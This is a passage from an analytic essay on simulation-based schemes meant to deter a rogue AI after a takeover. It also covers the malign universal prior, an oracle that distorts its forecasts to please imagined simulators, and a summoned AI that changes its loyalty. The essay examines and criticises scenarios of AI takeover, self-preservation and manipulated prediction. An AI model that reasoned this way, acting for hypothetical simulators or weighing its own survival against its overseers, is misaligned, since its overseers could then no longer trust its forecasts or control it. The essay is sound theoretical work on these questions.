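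Soares then argued, roughly, that a real AI could tell it was real. Suppose that history really produces 1,000 kinds of rogue AI, but a billion other kinds look just as plausible to the survivors. Only about one in a million of their simulations will then contain a kind that really occurs. An AI that knew it was one of the 1,000 would have good reason to think it was real. Matolcsi answered that a young AI would be no better than the survivors at recognising which kinds occur. They discussed settling their disagreement with a $100 bet and a panel of judges. Matolcsi's answer seems right about an AI that has only just taken over, which is the only kind his plan tries to influence. But his answer would fail if the AI could delay its decision until it knew more.

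### Whether future people would keep the promise

Humanity will already have survived by the time anyone can run these simulations, so giving a simulated AI ten planets won't make the survivors any safer. They would be like someone in *Counterfactual Mugging* who has lost the coin toss and hands over $100 for the sake of a prize she now knows she won't get.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory but no longer fully endorses it, doubted in a comment on Matolcsi's post that anyone today could commit to the plan, because nothing people do now would bind them in the distant future. He compared it to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, then ignores the vow as an adult.

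Matolcsi conceded that he couldn't bind his future self. But he thought a child who solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures would probably keep his word as an adult, and that the plan requires no more. Wei Dai objected that a rich adult hardly misses the money because he has already bought most of what he wants. If future people think that twice as many planets can hold twice as much happiness, they will never reach that point, and every planet they give away will seem a real loss.

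Matolcsi worried about this himself. He wanted the deal because he feared that an AI would kill everyone he loved. After a million years of safety, he might no longer feel that fear, and might decide that ten planets full of happy people were worth more than one planet in a world he would never see. Another commenter advised him to promise only to think carefully about the plan. He was reluctant, because he suspected that his future self would do so and then keep the planets. He asked whether he could instead promise to go ahead if he found no serious new drawbacks and the tradeoff still looked roughly as it had in 2024.

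The AI doesn't need to be sure that people will keep their side of the deal. One reader suggested that it would put the chance at about a half and still accept. If k is the probability that a successful civilisation carries out the plan, the reward has to be 1/k times as large, so a k of one half only doubles it. Wei Dai's doubt is a much bigger problem if it applies to everyone, because k could then be close to zero. Matolcsi needs only a few people to still act on their old fears and be free to spend their own planets, which seems quite likely if people in the future are as varied as they are now.

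Matolcsi hopes that the AI will read his post and take it as evidence that people like him would carry out the plan. The post is better evidence than the boxed AI's message, which would be just as useful to an AI that had made no copies. But someone who feared AI and never intended to carry out the plan might have written the same post.

### Whether an offer escapes the case for refusing

The policy argument for refusing is that nobody gains by threatening an agent who will predictably refuse. It applies only if the agent would have been better off without the practice of making such threats. An agent that refused a good offer for the same reason would just lose the benefit.

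The AI in the first calculation faces a threat. If nobody ran simulations, it would know it was real, defect and get 50. Because people do run them, it cooperates and averages 0. It would do better if it always defected, provided people could foresee this and so wouldn't simulate it.

Nelson's AI is in a different position. Although he called his proposal deterrence, it is an offer if the AI cares only about whether the calculation gets done. Suppose the AI thinks there was a 20 percent chance that people would build a friendly AI, and that they would then make one copy of Nelson's AI. Without the promise, the calculation gets done only if the AI is real and takes the Earth, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. With the promise, the chance rises to 0.90 if the AI spares humanity and stays at 0.79 if it defects. People switch off a copy that defects, but without the promise there would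 have been no copy, and nobody would have done the calculation in the future where people built a friendly AI.

Deafness looked attractive earlier because a deaf AI that people didn't simulate would have a 0.99 chance of success. That figure leaves out the future in which the AI never exists. An AI that cared about its own success and didn't mind never existing would ignore that future, but an AI that wanted the answer found, no matter which machine found it, would have to include it.

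Matolcsi's plan is an offer to a paperclip maximiser rather than a threat, because the AI can turn it down and be no worse off than it would be without the plan. Without the plan, it gets no planets in the worlds where humanity succeeds. Matolcsi rejects torturing simulated AIs, mainly because he thinks it would be wrong, and says that any AI people create should end up glad to have been created.

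It is harder to say this of his terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. If it merely spared humanity, he would toss a coin and switch it off half the time, and if it did neither, it would have at most a 25 percent chance. Suppose that such an AI has an even chance of being simulated, and that if it is real it has a 99 percent chance of surviving if it keeps power and a 95 percent chance if it hands power over:

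| | Survival if real | Survival if simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over power | 95% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Spare humanity but keep power | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| Do neither | 99% | 25% | 62% |

Under the plan, this AI's best choice is to hand over power. But if nobody ran simulations, it would be certain that it was real and would have a 99 percent chance of surviving. The plan leaves it slightly worse off if it hands over power and much worse off if it doesn't, so the plan is a threat to it. Soares similarly said that an AI that cared about how its copies fared on average would see the offer as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi could drop the coin toss and let every copy live, but then an AI that wanted only to survive would have no reason to cooperate.

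The argument for refusing a threat doesn't apply to an offer if the AI wants something in the outside world and the simulators would give it more of that than it gives up. The argument still applies if the AI cares mainly about what happens to itself. Matolcsi thought that people would have an even better bargaining position with this kind of AI, since it would lose so little by giving them the Earth, though it also has the best reason to ignore them.

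### A belief instead of a promise

A more recent proposal, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), describes a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which someone runs our world as a simulation for what humanity produces. In this worldview, an AI that harms humanity undermines the simulation's purpose and makes it more likely that whoever runs it will act against the AI or end the simulation. The AI can't tell how much harm they will tolerate. The proposal doesn't require humans to threaten the AI or offer it anything.

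Let p be the AI's credence in this worldview, q the probability that a given harm would provoke the simulators, and L what the AI would lose if it did. The expected loss is p × q × L. *A testable framework for AI alignment* concedes that the deterrent grows and shrinks with p, and that an AI that doesn't believe the worldview has nothing to fear from it. But it argues that because the AI can't estimate q and L is very large, even a moderate p may make caution the only rational choice. This doesn't follow, because not knowing q is no reason to think it high. Suppose p is 0.1, L is 10,000, and the AI would gain 5 by doing the harm. If q is one in ten, the expected loss is 100 and the AI is deterred, but if q is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only 0.01 and it isn't.

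One advantage of the proposal over a threat to switch off a particular AI is that fear of the simulators gives the AI no reason to resist when people want to turn it off. The loss comes from the end of the whole simulation, and people can shut down one AI without ending the simulation.

Nelson and Matolcsi rely on somebody eventually running simulations, or at least being likely to. Simulation Theology relies only on the AI's belief in simulators, which makes that belief easy to rebut, much as Darwin rebutted Paley. If people train an AI to hold this worldview because it makes the AI safer, the training explains the belief whether or not any simulators exist. An AI that learned this should lower p to whatever the rest of its evidence supports.

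## A predictor that many simulators might have made

Nelson and Matolcsi wanted an AI to read about their plans and take them into account. An AI might also end up serving a simulator who has never told it anything. The clearest example is an AI that people use only for forecasts. It doesn't care about planets, paperclips or its own survival, so nobody can threaten it or offer it anything. But it tries to predict correctly what it will observe, and if it is in a simulation, whoever runs the simulation decides what it observes.

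### The oracle and the aliens

Matolcsi tells a story about such an AI in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best forecast. Neighbouring aliens demand territory. People ask the oracle how likely it is that their president, looking back in ten years, will approve of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in. By any ordinary calculation they should fight, because they would very probably win and the demands are costly and unjust. The oracle reasons differently:

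1. A simulation that contains only an oracle and its observations is cheap to run, so there could be millions of simulated crises like this one for every real one.
2. It is therefore probably in a simulation.
3. A likely reason for running such simulations is to influence real oracles, which can't tell that they are real and whose forecasts real civilisations act on.
4. The aliens' values are probably more common than human values among the civilisations that might exist, so the simulators probably want the aliens to do well.
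5. They will therefore show it a disapproving president if the humans fight and an approving one if they give in.

So it forecasts that the president will approve of giving in, and the humans hand over a planet.

Suppose that in the real world there is a 90 percent chance that the president would approve of a war and a 20 percent chance that he or she would approve of a surrender. If the oracle is 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation of this kind, it gives war a 4.5 percent chance of approval and surrender a 96 percent chance. It gives surrender the higher chance whenever its probability of being simulated is above 7/17, or about 41 percent.

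The simulators haven't threatened anyone, and the oracle has no reason to care about a president's disapproval. It has excellent evidence that humans built it, but a simulated oracle would have the same evidence.

One commenter replied that an oracle that forecasts well only in simulations is a bad oracle. Another said that its builders should make it care only about accuracy in the real world. Both are right, but someone would have to know how to build such an oracle. Matolcsi agrees that training is unlikely to produce the oracle in his story, and doubts the argument will matter in practice soon.

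### What the farmer knows

As the aliens take a border farmer's family into bondage, he asks the oracle why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle says that this would be a good point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him.

The oracle and the farmer could both be reasoning well. Suppose that for each real crisis there are a million simulations containing only an oracle, and ten simulations of the whole world run for other purposes. If the oracle is equally likely to be in any of them, it should be about 99.999 percent sure that it is alone. The farmer knows that he has a family and a life, so he can rule out the million, which leaves him one chance in 11 of being real. He can't pass his evidence on to the oracle, because a simulated oracle could hear the same words from a farmer who didn't exist.

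Matolcsi thinks the humans made a worse mistake by asking for probabilities at all. Even if the oracle assumed that the humans existed, it might conclude that they were all in a simulation together. But their decision matters far more if they are real. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for each real one, and a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The real crisis then matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones combined. So the humans should act as if their crisis is real, even though it is almost certainly simulated.

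Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks simulators would be especially interested in moments when people think about simulations. He therefore believed that while writing he was probably in a short simulation that would end when he finished, perhaps after a message of thanks appeared in the sky. He still wouldn't have bet a friend $100 that the message would appear, because the money would be worthless to him if he won.

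This is good advice for people who want to do as much good as they can, but Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for someone selfish. A simulator could also raise the stakes inside the simulation, for instance by filling it with conscious people and torturing them if the humans chose war. The humans would then have to weigh that suffering too, however small their simulated world was.

### Christiano and the universal prior

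Matolcsi's story simplifies an argument that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in 2016. The argument concerns the universal prior, a way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, based on the work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The prior gives every possible computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. To predict what comes after 0101, you compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. Nobody can carry out the whole calculation, but it serves as an ideal for how to learn from evidence.

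A program's running time makes no difference to its weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can count for a great deal. Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* how this might go wrong:

1. A universe with simple laws takes very little code. Programmers have written the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in as few as six bytes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for a universe where intelligent life evolves, including a rule for reading a sequence of digits off it.
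2. The inhabitants might work out how simple their universe is. They would then realise that anyone elsewhere who used the universal prior would be giving weight to what happened in it.
3. They could guess where a short program would read its digits, such as from one particular cell, and use that place to spell out accurate predictions of what the user was about to see.
4. When the user faced an important decision, they could switch to a false prediction that led to the choice they wanted.

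A program that simulates our own universe may not have more weight than one that simulates the other universe, because it also needs a lot of code to pick out one camera on one planet. The other program doesn't need that code, since the inhabitants of its universe can work out for themselves which observers are about to decide something important. Xu guesses that they could gain a factor of between a million and a billion in weight by concentrating on users whose version of the prior favours them, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these gains are equivalent to making their program about 30 to 40 bits shorter.

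*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a program can't simulate someone who uses the universal prior, because nobody can compute it. Matolcsi thinks reasonable guesses would be enough for everyone involved. Another critic pointed out that these beings can't see what their program prints, so they would never know which cell to change. Christiano replied that they could try many likely places with little effort, without finding out whether any had worked.

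Matolcsi calls this a special case because only the source of the simulators' influence is different. His simulators get it by running many simulations, while Christiano's may run only one, which has a lot of weight because it takes so little code to describe. You need weights like these if the universe is infinite, since there would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and you couldn't compare them by counting.

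*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) compares Christiano's reasoning to an argument for God. In that argument, you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being who cares about you made the universe, and you should work out what he wants in case he punishes you. The comparison fits because the universal prior doesn't assume that its user is part of the world. It therefore treats getting observations from a robot's camera, rather than from inside a star, as a coincidence that needs explaining. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain it. But the coincidence doesn't seem to need explaining, since nothing inside a star is making predictions. The paper concludes that Christiano's argument has no obvious logical flaw but probably doesn't apply in practice.

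### The being who was summoned

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior, and tells a story to show why. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to repair a weakness in the cosmos before monsters break through. Their spell gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon learns how to make the repair, but it wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate its point of view so that it would conclude it was in a simulation. It decides that these civilisations are the ones who really summoned it, and starts doing what they want.

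Nobody has threatened this being either. It obeys its creator because the wizards made it want to, and it changes sides because it comes to believe that someone else created it. The wizards would have done better to make it care about them in particular, since someone else could turn out to fit the description "whoever summoned me".

Another reader similarly said that no theory about the cosmos would persuade him to stab his family, because he is attached to the people in front of him. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that stabbing them would send them all to heaven and that sparing them would send them to hell. People let surgeons cut open those they love for a much smaller benefit. So caring about the wizards in particular would stop the being from changing sides, but the being could still harm them if it had false beliefs about what was good for them.

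### Whether the demands cancel out

A predictor that thinks it may be simulated has to guess what its simulators want. One of Matolcsi's readers raised the many-gods objection that the oracle's simulators might be humans who won the war and are trying to undo the aliens' influence. As before, the objection depends on whether the rival simulators are equally likely.

Suppose that some simulators favour the humans and show the president approving of war and disapproving of surrender. For the oracle, they would cancel out the simulators that favour the aliens only if the two groups were almost exactly equal. If the oracle is 95 percent sure that it is simulated, it will recommend surrender if more than about 52 percent of its possible simulators favour the aliens. If there are a million simulations for each real crisis, a lead of less than one in a million is enough. The oracle loses nothing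 when the humans surrender, so it can't ignore a small difference the way a person choosing between two claimants can when obeying means giving something up.

Matolcsi also replied that all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what the possible simulators want and does it. Xu doubts that the demands would cancel out in Christiano's version, because the simplest universe could easily outweigh all the others. Even if 100 universes had equal influence and wanted different things, each could try to exert its influence with a probability of 1 percent, which would give each a hundredth of the resources on average. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes Wei Dai as saying that people in this position would have strong reason to work out in which direction their simulators were exerting influence.

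One commenter on Matolcsi's story pointed out that beings with almost any values would want more computing power and might run simulations, so being in one tells you very little about the values of whoever runs it. This doesn't show that the demands of different possible simulators balance, but people who would lose a planet by surrendering need a better reason to surrender than a slight imbalance they can't measure.

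### Whether the most numerous simulators prevail

You might instead try to please whoever runs the most simulations, since you are most likely to be in one of theirs. *Our Reality* (2025) argues that our simulator is probably a paperclip maximiser. Such an AI could control thousands of galaxies and would want to know what rival superintelligences it might meet as it expanded, so it would simulate many species on the verge of building a superintelligence. *Our Reality* predicts that our simulation will end or restart once we lose control to an AI or make sure we never build one.

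Even if this is right, it is unclear what we should do about it. This simulator wants to learn what unsimulated species do, so it would want us to behave as if we were unsimulated. It demands nothing, and it has no reason to reward or punish us. One commenter therefore said he would follow much the same policy whether or not he was simulated.

Another commenter rejected the counting itself. He thinks you needn't care about most simulations of yourself, just as you needn't care if someone you will never meet writes down an enormous number that encodes your mind. A third replied that if you are simulated, your simulators can switch you off, so what they conclude about you matters. That is a good reason for a selfish person to care, but she can't use it to decide what to do unless she knows what the simulators are looking for.

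Giving in to the most numerous simulators would also encourage them to make more simulations, just as paying anyone who presents a signature would encourage forgery. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* would therefore treat such simulators like blackmailers and refuse to do what they want. Another replied that you can't choose to ignore your own beliefs, since a false belief planted by a simulator would look to you like any other belief about how the world works.

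This is a serious problem for the oracle, because it only reports its predictions and has no policy of refusing. Its users can adopt such a policy and ignore any forecast that depends on simulators. Xu similarly suggests that if every civilisation distrusted the universal prior, none would have a reason to manipulate it, although manipulation would become worthwhile again if even a few trusted it.

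### Norms that most simulators would share

The researcher Andrew Critch thinks you can avoid guessing what any particular simulator wants. His essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) is about acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Critch thinks the parties could reason about each other with short arguments and wouldn't have to simulate each other, as people often imagine. Simulation would be wasteful, since A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on. He also thinks the parties would do better to work out what civilisations in general value than to make a separate deal with each one.

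Critch's later essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes how you might find out what they value. Schelling observed that two people who have to meet in a city but can't communicate will often both go to its most famous landmark. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings trying to give the same answer to a moral question, also without communicating. They all know the question and the pressures to survive and grow that shape successful civilisations. If they would converge on the answer that stealing is bad, stealing is bad in Critch's sense.

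He thinks you can often find such answers without simulating anyone. For example, a program that starts at zero and adds three until it reaches at least 1,000 will finish at 1,002, and you can work this out without noticing that it passes through 501. He claims only that these norms deserve some weight, partly because simulators may be less likely to shut down a civilisation that respects them.

Several readers doubted there would be much agreement. One thought that "stealing is bad" seems obvious to us only because of how humans happen to live. Another imagined that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we haven't discovered, in which case we are breaking a norm we know nothing about. A reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* asked who belongs to the population. We may count beings who succeed at being a civilisation like ours, but others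 would count those who succeed at being like theirs. If those others weighted beings by resources, an AI that had consumed its home planet might count for more than everyone who had lived there.

Another difficulty arises if one party created the other. One reader of *Acausal normalcy* took the partners to be everyone who honestly tries to find and follow the norms, which excludes anyone who exploits the others. But excluding a simulator from future trades doesn't protect the people inside its computer. Another reader doubted Critch's view that the shared norms would include respect for boundaries. He thought that people respect one another's boundaries because those who don't are likely to get hurt, and a creature usually can't hurt its simulator.

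Shared norms also can't correct the oracle's forecast. Most civilisations might agree that it is wrong to take territory by threats, and humans who accepted this would have another reason to fight. But the oracle is trying to predict the simulators most likely to be simulating it, and someone who tricks oracles into giving away planets may not care what most civilisations think.

Critch also suggests that what we should do depends on why someone made our world. If it is a copy of another world, he might carry on as usual, to help the simulators learn about the original. If it is what he calls a vivarium, a home for a new kind of life, he might look for instructions from its creators. Helping is generous in either case, but it is hard to get from a creator's purpose to a duty to serve it, as we saw with the arguments about God's authority.

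### Simulators who fear their own simulators

Even a simulator who ignores shared norms might fear someone more powerful. Bostrom pointed out in his 2003 paper that the people who run a simulation may be simulated themselves, as may their own simulators. Nobody could be sure of being at the bottom of the chain, in the one world that isn't simulated. Everyone would therefore have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the people at the bottom would then have a reason to behave well, which would give everyone else more reason to do so.

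Suppose a creator threatens to torture you. Carrying out the threat would be worth 5 to it, because it wants its other creatures to take it seriously. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance it is simulated, and it would lose 1,000 if its own simulator punished it. If it thinks one simulator in 100 would punish cruelty, its expected loss is 3 and it will go ahead. If it thinks two in 100 would, its expected loss is 6 and it will stop. But some simulators might punish mercy, so the creator has to subtract the probability of that from the probability that its simulator would punish cruelty.

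Bostrom's chain gives each simulator a reason to be kind, but less clearly a reason to punish a cruel creator. Punishing takes effort, and a simulator who is only watching out of curiosity may not bother. People have been cruel to one another for thousands of years without any simulator visibly stepping in. If we are simulated, this is some evidence that our simulators don't punish cruelty, or at least that they wait until after death.

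Bostrom also noted that simulating a civilisation advanced enough to run its own simulations would take a great deal of computing power, so its simulators might switch it off before it reached that stage. A creator that is already simulating you therefore has some reason to think that nobody is simulating it.

If the being feared its own simulator only a little, your decision wouldn't change. In the opening example, you should comply if the probability that refusing would get you hurt is above 0.1, and that probability was 0.45 once the being had shown its power. Fear would have to stop the being from carrying out more than seven in nine of its threats before refusing became the better choice.

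Scott Alexander's 2011 short story describes a stronger kind of restraint. A new superintelligence wakes up in a universe nearly 13 billion years old and realises that an older one almost certainly exists and could destroy it. It builds a model of the oldest one in its mind and threatens to use terrible weapons unless they can agree on terms. The model replies that even the oldest superintelligence couldn't have known it was the oldest when it woke up, so each one would do well to promise to spare the weak if the strong have made the same promise. The new superintelligence agrees, and the model then asks it to spare any living species that might one day build a superintelligence. It refuses at first, because beings who don't exist have no leverage, but gives in when the model threatens to destroy anyone who hasn't made this promise.

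Alexander's superintelligences make their promises before they know who is stronger, when each has something to gain from them. A creator that threatens you already knows it is stronger than you, and has nothing to gain from promising to spare you unless it fears someone stronger still. The new superintelligence has also only modeled the older one, not communicated with it. If the older one never made the promise, the new one has agreed to restrain itself and is no safer than before.
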